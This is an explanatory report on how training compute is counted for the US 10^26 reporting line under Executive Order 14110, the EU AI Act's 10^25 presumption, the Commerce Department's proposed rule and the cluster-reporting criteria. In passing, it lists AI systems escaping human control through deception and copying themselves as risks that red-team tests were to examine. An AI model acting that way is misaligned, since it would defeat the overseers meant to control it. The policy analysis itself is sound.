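# How training compute is counted for the US and EU thresholds on AI models

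## What training compute is and how a law uses it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023 governments have used this total to pick out the models that deserve closer attention. In October 2023 a United States executive order set reporting duties for companies whose models took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train. Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Regulators presume that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies.

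President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025, but the AI Act's threshold still applies, and American states have put the 10^26 figure into their own laws. It therefore still matters what the count includes and who does the counting.

### From parameters to a count

A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the computer first runs a forward pass, using the parameters in a series of multiplications and additions to predict the next token. It then runs a backward pass, which compares the prediction with the actual next token and works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and which way to adjust it. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations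 as the forward pass, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models.

Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The total number of operations depends on the size of the model and the amount of data, and hardly at all on the subject of the data. For a given model, training on a trillion tokens of virology papers takes the same number of operations as training on a trillion tokens of cooking blogs.

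Training has two stages. Pre-training is the first large run, on broad data. Post-training refines the result, either by further training on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that achieve some goal and penalises others. Whether a legal count should include post-training is disputed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued for counting pre-training alone. They wrote that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the pre-training total, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They added that researchers had measured the link between compute and performance only for pre-training, and that companies fine-tune the same model so many times that a fresh count for each version would be very burdensome. The AI Act's recitals, by contrast, include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in what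 the Act calls the cumulative amount of computation.

Heim and Koessler's 1% argument, that post-training is too small to matter, no longer holds. Until about September 2024, most language models took 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Then developers found the reinforcement-learning methods used for "reasoning" models, which made extra compute in post-training improve models at least as much as extra compute in pre-training. The AI company xAI said that its Grok 4 model used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as Grok 3 had, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Heim and Koessler's practical objection, about recounting every fine-tuned version, still holds.

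### A total and a speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition on numbers with a fractional part. The US *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined the term slightly more widely, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment stores a value, and engineers do not normally count it. The order also defined integer operations, which use whole numbers. Heim and Koessler accept counting all types together, since most training uses floating-point arithmetic today but might not always.

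FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s. FLOP is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, a speed that describes a chip or cluster whether or not it is being used for training. Heim and Koessler give an example with Nvidia's A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second (312 TFLOP/s). A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 A100s at full speed.

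No cluster runs at full speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. A training run's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. At 35%, about 12,000 A100s would need 90 days to reach 10^25 operations. In a later analysis, Epoch AI assumed lower figures of 15 to 35% for pre-training and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. The figure for reinforcement learning is lower because the model spends much of the run generating text, which keeps the chips less busy. A month of reinforcement learning therefore adds fewer operations to the count than a month of pre-training on the same machines.

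A faster cluster can train a given model in less time without changing its training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs in a month, each with the same training compute as the original.

A chip's speed depends partly on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. FP16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to work with. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists a peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8 for Nvidia's H100, the chip behind most of the training compute in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI gives the closely related H800 a peak of 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, about half as much. Epoch AI doesn't adjust its counts for precision, so an operation counts the same whatever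 the number of bits. If a developer switches a training run from FP16 to FP8, the count doesn't change, but the run can finish in as little as half the time. An outsider who knows only the chips and the dates has to guess the precision, and a wrong guess between FP8 and FP16 doubles or halves the estimate.

### Why anyone expected a count to track capability

Regulating AI models by counting operations makes sense because of scaling laws. Researchers found that when they trained the same kind of model with more compute, its loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data, fell along a smooth and predictable curve. Models with lower loss tend to do better on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails after many people have come to rely on it.

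This links compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, acknowledge that none of these links is perfect and that compute is therefore "a very crude proxy for risk". On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, though some of those reversals disappeared with still larger models. The last link is the weakest, since risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well hospitals, power companies and other institutions can withstand it.

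Scaling laws also compare models built by the same recipe, and recipes change. Based on outside estimates, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run likely took less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on tasks such as coding and search because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably used more compute in total. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than developers had used for any other model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. These cases don't refute scaling laws, because the recipes differed, but they do make it risky to rank two companies' models by their compute counts.

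Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is still useful to lawmakers, mostly because of timing and convenience. Capability tests need a finished model, but a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and has good reason to because it has to book the chips. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. Runs that use more compute also cost more. At an optimistic rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost at about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26, which keeps most universities and start-ups out of scope.

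### Three things a law can do with the number

A threshold can trigger a reporting requirement, as it did in the US order. A company developing or planning a model above 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things. Crossing the threshold did not show whether the model was dangerous, and a company with a harmless model only had to do some paperwork.

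A threshold can also create a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the authorities adopt unless the other side shows otherwise. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk class. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, must notify the European Commission and may argue that the model does not belong in that class. The count is treated as evidence, and it mainly serves to put the burden of arguing on the provider.

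A threshold can also trigger duties that last beyond a single filing. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep both the model and its hardware secure. The AI Act imposes these duties through the presumption, but a legislature could instead write the number directly into the definition of who owes them. A developer with a harmless model above the threshold could then dispute only the calculation of its training compute.

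Which of these is reasonable depends on how good a proxy compute is. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter, more provisional duties. They would use the compute count as a first filter to alert the regulator and require the company to test the model, then use the test results to decide what safeguards it needs. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similarly simple number. It requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

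### The largest training runs, 2023 and since

When President Biden signed the order, the largest known model was GPT-4, which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists as the first to pass 10^25 operations. The table gives outside estimates of training compute. The first four come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25, and the Grok 4 figure comes from a mid-2026 summary in which Epoch AI still called it the largest known run.

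| Model | Announced | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | "Low-precision"; from second-hand reports of chips and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | "Low-precision"; partly inferred from test scores |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | "Low-precision"; other evidence points higher |
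| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | "High-precision" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Rests on vague company statements |

In autumn 2023, the US threshold of 10^26 operations was nearly five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, the largest known model. The threshold the EU later adopted, 10^25, was about half of GPT-4's estimated total. The largest known training compute rose about 24-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4. That is about fourfold a year, near the slow end of the four- to sixfold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

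Estimates of training compute are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's methods page uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" entry, a label that stands for a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, this would put GPT-4 anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 operations, a range that runs from below the EU threshold to above the US one. The label probably overstates the uncertainty in compute, because Epoch AI bases it on the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameters and dataset size), which may not be compute.

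Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of the American threshold. The table gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations, but for an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilisation in FP16, that gives between 9 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26. The figures for Grok 4 may also be inconsistent. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. If the model used 5 × 10^26 operations, the chips averaged about 57% of their FP16 peak, which is higher than is usual for large runs. Either the chip-hours or the operation count may be off, or xAI may have trained partly in FP8.

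Heim and Koessler thought that the exact counting method was not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a model far from a threshold, but for a model within a factor of two or three of it, the method decides whether the law applies. Only the developer has the training logs. Outsiders rely on press statements, so "largest known" means only the largest that they have been able to estimate.

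### The order, its revocation and the AI Act

- **30 October 2023.** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with the 10^26 reporting line.
- **August 2024.** The AI Act enters into force, with the presumption at 10^25.
- **20 January 2025.** President Trump revokes the order through Executive Order 14148, a step that the White House reported to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025).
- **February 2025.** xAI releases Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimate above 10^26. The US line had lapsed a few weeks earlier, though while it stood it also covered models still in development.
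- **2 June 2026.** President Trump signs a new order on advanced AI. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but it contains no compute threshold. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models" with the help of a classified test of their hacking abilities, and developers take part voluntarily.

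## Executive Order 14110 and the 10^26 line

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary to define the technical conditions that would bring a model under this duty, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to keep those conditions up to date. Until the Secretary defined them, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of a virus.

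Both numbers were therefore interim values. The order set no date by which Commerce had to replace them, and Commerce never did.

In Section 4.2, Biden also directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking. Until Commerce defined those models, the threshold was again 10^26 operations, but only for training on a computing cluster above a certain speed. This part relied on emergency economic powers, while the duty on developers relied on the Defense Production Act.

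### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model has five parts. The model is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning by predicting parts of its training data instead of relying on human-written labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards that stop users from reaching those abilities.

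The part about dangerous tasks largely determines which models qualify, but nobody knew how to apply it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a military-affairs think tank, explained in Henshall (2023), *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, that experts could not yet say which models were dangerous enough. The order also covered planned models, which are even harder to judge. A count of operations avoids this problem because a developer can estimate it in advance.

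As written, the interim rule applied to "any model" above the threshold. A company with a model of 2 × 10^26 operations could not have avoided the duty by showing that the model was useless for hacking or weapons.

### What a company above the line had to report

The company had to describe its current and planned training, including its physical and online protections against spies and thieves. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights and how it guarded them. It also had to share the results of its red-team tests and what it had done to fix the problems they found. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, a company had to share the results of any tests it had run in four areas: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's ability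 to copy itself.

The order required companies only to report on their red-teaming and the security of their model weights. A company that had run no tests and had poor security could have complied by reporting that. Heim and Koessler overstate the requirement in their introduction, where they say companies had to conduct red-teaming and secure their weights.

The order also did not say what would happen after a report that raised concerns. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, called this "totally unclear" in Henshall's article. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to block the model's release or even order its deletion. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought that using the Defense Production Act that way would be a stretch.

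The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand records and reports to study whether American industry can support that defense. Blanchard considered even using the Act for disclosure "very aggressive" and open to legal challenge, but he doubted that anyone would sue, since nearly all the companies concerned were already working with the government on safety voluntarily.

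Republicans in Congress also objected. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that Biden had used the Act on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). At a House hearing, a member from South Carolina called the reporting duty illegal and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general. She argued that the Act exists to secure critical goods in a war or emergency, and that AI is not a temporary emergency. This is a serious objection to using the Act as a permanent system of oversight, but a weaker one to a request for information, which the Act expressly allows.

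### Where 10^26 came from

The idea of a reporting duty was already circulating in April 2023, when Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, recommended in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models.

The figure of 10^26 was in print by July 2023, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They used it twice as an example in an appendix on how a law might define the models it covers. They suggested that a regulator could treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. They also suggested exempting models below "(say)" 10^26 at first, so that small and academic developers would know the rules did not apply to them. They estimated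 that the compute for a run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more.

They wrote that no broadly capable model yet seemed to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, that no rigorous method could predict which planned model would, and that they had no definite recommendation. They did not claim that danger begins at 10^26. They also pointed out two weaknesses of any fixed threshold. First, algorithms improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. They suggested that the threshold might fall by a formula, much as some sums in American law rise with inflation. Second, someone could download an open model trained with just under the threshold and train it past the threshold. Biden's order addressed the first weakness only with a general instruction to update the conditions, and section 4.2(b) did not address the second.

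Officials explained the number only briefly. Scharre told Henshall that, at a briefing he attended before the order's release, an administration official said the threshold would not cover current models but would probably cover the next generation. An unnamed senior official gave CIO Dive much the same account but used the words "my understanding is", which suggests that the official had not chosen the number.

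The figures fit this account. The threshold was about five times the estimate for GPT-4, and training compute had been doubling every six months, as Henshall reported. At that pace the largest models would reach the threshold in about 14 months, so a successor to GPT-4 could have crossed it around May 2024. Grok 3, the first model known to have crossed it, came out nine months later. There was little public evidence for the officials' claim, though. Neither OpenAI nor Google had disclosed the training compute of its best models, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*.

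That article and CIO Dive's both gave the threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, which confuses a total with a speed. A computer that fast would need about 100 billion of Nvidia's H800 chips.

In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts to the White House and had been particularly involved in section 4. He was relying on reporting by Politico, and a RAND spokesperson had described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, had made in testimony to the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2023) six weeks before the signing. The letter is hostile, and it also presents the order as a plan to control speech, which section 4.2 does not bear out. Even if Cruz's account of the drafting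 is right, it doesn't explain the choice of 10^26.

The only reason supported by evidence is that the administration wanted a line just above the existing models, and that evidence is second-hand or from an unnamed official. Other explanations are inferences. The drafters may have taken the figure from Anderljung and colleagues, whose paper gave the same number three months earlier. But 10^26 is also the first power of ten above the estimate for GPT-4, so anyone looking for a round number slightly beyond the largest model would have arrived at it without reading the paper. There is also no direct evidence that the administration chose 10^26 to spare small developers, though the threshold did spare them.

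*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a paper critical of compute thresholds, calls the 10^26 line arbitrary. The criticism is correct if the line was meant to mark where models become dangerous, because nobody had shown that anything changes at that point. It has less force if the line was only meant to separate the next generation of models from the current one, since many numbers between GPT-4 and its successors would have done that, and a round one is easy to remember.

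### The lower line for biology

Section 4.2 gives no reason for setting the biological line a thousand times lower, and neither do the officials' reported remarks. The most likely explanation, though it is an inference, is that models trained on genetic or protein sequences are much smaller than general chatbots, so a line at 10^26 would have missed all of them, including any that could help someone design a pathogen. The first danger listed in the order's definition is weapons that non-experts could make. Heim and Koessler also accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks.

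The 10^26 line and the 10^23 line for biological models would have affected very different groups. If a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimate, a run of 10^23 costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. A hundred of Nvidia's A100 chips at 35% of their top speed would finish it in about 15 weeks. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended a high threshold partly to avoid covering academics, but the biological line was low enough to include them.

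The 10^23 line for biological sequence data was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the order. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is both "trained on broad data" and useful "across a wide range of contexts", and a model trained almost entirely on gene sequences does not obviously meet either requirement. The interim rule avoided this problem by covering any model above the compute threshold. And although the order defines terms such as "omics" and "synthetic biology", it does not define "biological sequence data" or "primarily". A model trained on virology papers would presumably have fallen under the 10^26 line, because the papers are ordinary text, while a model trained on the genomes those papers discuss would have fallen under 10^23. If a developer used half of each, the order gave no way to tell which line applied.

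### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

Commerce's first step was a mandatory survey. Its Bureau of Industry and Security sent it on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The bureau has powers under the Defense Production Act because, besides administering export controls, it surveys industries that matter to national defense.

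In September 2024 the bureau proposed to make the reporting permanent, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, anyone who was doing a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months, would have to notify the bureau by email. The bureau would reply with questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the line would still have to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report.

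The bureau changed the separate criteria for computing clusters but kept 10^26 for models. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the model threshold was above the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". The paperwork would take about 5,000 hours a year in total, or roughly 330 hours per company if there were 15. That is about two months' work for one person, a small burden for companies of that size.

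The proposal justified its requirements in terms of military supply, as the Defense Production Act requires. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and surveillance equipment use AI, so the government has to know which companies can build the best models and whether those models are reliable and safe from attack. In its announcement, the bureau also mentioned the risk of misuse by foreign adversaries and non-state groups. It had to present the safety concerns that had led to the order as questions about the defense industry.

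#### What the bureau counted as training

The proposal defined training as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power". The bureau explicitly included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only pre-training.

It is less clear whether a company had to add the stages together. The order referred to a model "trained using" a quantity of computing power, which suggests one total for each model. The proposal referred to a "training run" of more than 10^26 operations, and it defined a training run as any process by which a model learns. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would have exceeded the line with a total of 1.2 × 10^26, but it could have argued that these were two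 runs, each below the line. The bureau probably wanted the total, since it otherwise had little reason to mention fine-tuning. But the proposal did not tell companies to add runs together, and this gap would have mattered more as reinforcement learning used more compute.

Generating synthetic training data appears to fall outside the definition, because the model that writes the data is not learning while it does so.

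The bureau did settle how to count a multiply-accumulate, in which the computer multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Training consists largely of these steps, and some people count each as one operation while others count it as two. The bureau chose two, which it described as the industry convention. A developer who counted one could have reported a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 8 × 10^25 and stayed below the line.

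#### Who and what the rule left out

The bureau left models trained mainly on biological sequence data to a separate survey, so the 10^23 line did not appear in the proposed regulation. The rule would have covered American citizens and residents, organisations formed under American law, and anyone located in the United States, but not a foreign company with no presence there. The bureau wrote that the word "company" could include academic institutions and research centres.

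The explanatory text and the regulation did not quite match on which models counted. The explanation applied the duty to the training of a dual-use foundation model, while the regulation applied it to "any AI model training run" above the line. The developer of a very large weather model would have had to notify the bureau under the regulation but probably not under the explanation. The bureau would then have sent the developer questions about dual-use foundation models that did not fit the weather model.

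#### Objections to the threshold

The bureau invited comments until 11 October 2024, including on the thresholds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* argues that small models trained on small datasets can also be the best at some task, so a rule based only on operations may miss the models that matter. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned in Henshall's article that a threshold could encourage companies to reach similar performance with less compute, especially if they feared that their reports would expose trade secrets. Heim and Koessler think this worry is overstated. With a given design and training method, less compute generally means a less capable model, so a company that cuts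 its compute to avoid the law also cuts the risk. They grant that better algorithms slowly weaken this link, but they see that as ordinary progress, not evasion. Their answer works if the training method stays the same, but it is weaker against a company that switches to a different method partly because the law doesn't count it.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as time passes. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. The bureau expected this kind of growth and planned to limit it by updating the threshold. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number of models. The same paper forecast about 14 to 16 models within a factor of ten of that run.

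### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to report at 10^26. The Biden administration's framework for controlling the spread of AI technology abroad had also placed requirements on "controlled models" above 10^26 operations, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

Trump's order of June 2026 relies on voluntary testing and does not restore the reporting duty. If a model passes the order's classified threshold for hacking ability, the government gets exclusive access to it for up to 30 days, according to Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this kind of test a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, but notes that the new order rules out mandatory licensing. Biden's order, however, could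 apply to a company that was still planning its model.

The proposed reporting rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and two months later Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which the rule was meant to carry out. The bureau had also cited the Defense Production Act and an older order that delegated the president's powers under the Act to departments as authority for the rule. Trump did not revoke either of these, so a future administration could try to demand similar reports without a new law, though it would face the same objections to using the Act. The January 2024 survey is the only round of mandatory reporting on models that the bureau is known to have carried out under Executive Order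 14110. The Act keeps the answers confidential, so the public doesn't know which companies reported plans for a run above 10^26, or whether any did.

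## The order's reporting rule for computing clusters

Section 4.2(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14110 also required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power to the government. A cluster is a group of computers that can work together on one job.

As with models, the order set interim criteria for clusters. The Federal Register text applied the reporting rule to machines that were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and that had a combined "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI".

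### What each clause excludes

The co-location clause excluded computing power spread over several sites. An owner with half of the threshold capacity in Virginia and the other half in Oregon did not have to report either site. The order did not define "datacenter", so it was unclear whether a large campus with many buildings counted as one.

The order includes the networking clause because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle. The clause excludes machines that have a lot of total computing power but can't train a model together, such as all the office computers of a large company. "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a fast path runs between them through other equipment. Servers normally connect through switches instead of directly to each other, so requiring direct connections would have excluded almost every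 cluster. Two halls in the same building with only a slow link between them would have counted as two clusters.

"Over 100" excludes links of exactly 100 Gbit/s, a standard network speed. The order doesn't specify whether the figure applies to each cable, each chip or each server. A server with eight 100 Gbit/s ports meets the threshold only if the ports are counted together, for a total of 800 Gbit/s.

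"Theoretical maximum" means that the owner must add up the chips' rated speeds. An owner whose cluster exceeded the threshold by this measure would still have to report it if the chips ran at only 40% of their peak in practice.

The words "for training AI" exclude hardware that is fast but can't train a model. The order counts integer operations, and a large bitcoin mine performs far more than 10^20 of them per second. However, its chips can compute only one function.

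### Why owners had to report

The order covered such clusters even if their owners never trained a model because, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, someone could potentially use them for a run above the 10^26 threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a reason closer to the purpose of the Defense Production Act. It wanted to know how many American companies had "the computing hardware necessary to develop dual-use foundation models", so that the government could judge whether the defense industry would have enough of these models.

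A cluster's owner and the developer using it are often different companies. Cloud companies own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. If only developers had been required to report, the government would have learned about training runs but little about who held the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) predicted that the cluster reports would help identify the companies that matter for overseeing the most advanced models. The order doesn't settle whether a company that rents a whole cluster for years "possesses" it. If such a company does, it and the cloud company would both have had to report the same machines.

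The government could also have used the reports to check developers' claims. If a company said it had no run above 10^26 but was renting a cluster that could do one in a month, officials would have had a reason to ask about it. The order did not require cluster owners to name their customers, though, so officials would have had to find out for themselves who was renting.

### From operations per second to days

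A cluster just large enough to report, at 10^20 operations per second, would need 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, at peak speed to reach the model reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. It would need about 29 days at 40% utilisation, and 33 to 77 days at the 15 to 35% that Epoch AI assumed for pre-training in its later analysis.

The order does not explain the choice of 10^20, but these times are a plausible reason. Companies already ran training for that long. They also ran it for longer, so the threshold missed many capable clusters. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a peak speed of 3 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the threshold, could finish a run of 10^26 in about 96 days, roughly as long as GPT-4's training took. *Governing Through the Cloud* also criticises the threshold as too high to capture every cluster able to train the most advanced models.

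### How many chips reach the line

The order does not set the number of chips that triggers the reporting rule, because each chip has several rated speeds, depending on the numerical precision of the calculations. DatacenterDynamics, an industry news site, noted in the week of the signing that the order does not specify a precision.

The ratings also depend on sparsity, a technique in which a chip skips multiplications by zero. Nvidia often advertises speeds that assume half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a convenient pattern, which doubles the rating. Ordinary training rarely benefits from this.

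The table shows how many H100s or chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation it would take to reach 10^20 operations per second. Epoch AI rates each Blackwell chip at about 2.5 H100s.

| Chip and rating | Peak speed per chip (TFLOP/s) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 989 | 101,000 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| H100, FP8 with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 |
| Blackwell, FP16 | about 2,500 | 40,000 |
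| Blackwell, FP8 | about 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Blackwell, as advertised (4-bit) | 20,000 | 5,000 |

The last row comes from advertising for a US Energy Department project. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reports that 110,000 Blackwell chips will deliver up to 2,200 exaFLOPS (2.2 × 10^21 operations per second), or 20,000 TFLOP/s per chip. Oracle's advertised speed for a planned system of 800,000 chips gives the same figure, and heise online's *Zettascale10* explains that Oracle counted operations on 4-bit numbers. Going from 8 bits to 4 only doubles a chip's speed, so the other doubling presumably comes from sparsity. Nobody would train a large model at anything near that speed, so the order's words "for training AI" are a good reason not to use it.

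The order's wording could mean FP16 or FP8, since developers can train in either. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is 1% below the threshold in FP16 and almost twice the threshold in FP8. DatacenterDynamics thought the White House most likely meant FP16, because AI companies usually report performance that way. Read literally, "theoretical maximum" favours FP8, because an H100's FP8 speed is the highest at which it can do useful training.

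*The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, put the line at about 50,000 H100s in FP16. It used the speed of 1,979 TFLOP/s from Nvidia's datasheet, which is the FP16 speed with sparsity. Without sparsity, the line is about 101,000 H100s. A client with 70,000 H100s would have wrongly concluded that it had to report under the FP16 reading.

Precision therefore matters more for the cluster threshold than for the model threshold. Switching from FP16 to FP8 doubles a cluster's rated speed but leaves a model's training compute unchanged. The 11.6-day figure also depends on the developer training in the precision used for the rating. A cluster of 50,500 H100s reaches the threshold in FP8, but if its owner trains in FP16, a run of 10^26 operations takes 23 days at peak speed and about 58 days at 40% utilisation.

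### The revision of September 2024

The bureau changed the cluster definition in its proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). It raised the networking figure from 100 to 300 Gbit/s and removed the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. It also specified that owners should calculate peak speed "without sparsity", which ruled out the third and last rows of the table. It still didn't name a precision, so an owner of 70,000 H100s would still not have known whether they had to report the cluster.

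The bureau did not explain the new networking figure, which likely excluded some older clusters. Clusters of A100 chips commonly used links of 200 Gbit/s, while H100 clusters commonly use 400. Removing the co-location test widened the rule's coverage by allowing an owner's sites to count together.

The proposal handled reports on clusters less carefully than reports on models. The order required owners to give a cluster's location and total computing power, but the proposed regulation did not require the bureau to ask about either. The required topics all concerned dual-use foundation models, so a cloud company that trained no models could have reported a new cluster and then received questions about red-teaming. The list of topics was not exhaustive, so the bureau could still have asked about location.

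It was also unclear how long the duty lasted. The regulation applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which sounds like a single event, but under the explanatory text companies would file every quarter for as long as they met the criteria. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, asked the same about clusters in continuous use. CCIA (2024), which represents internet and communications companies, proposed that owners simply confirm that such a cluster was still running.

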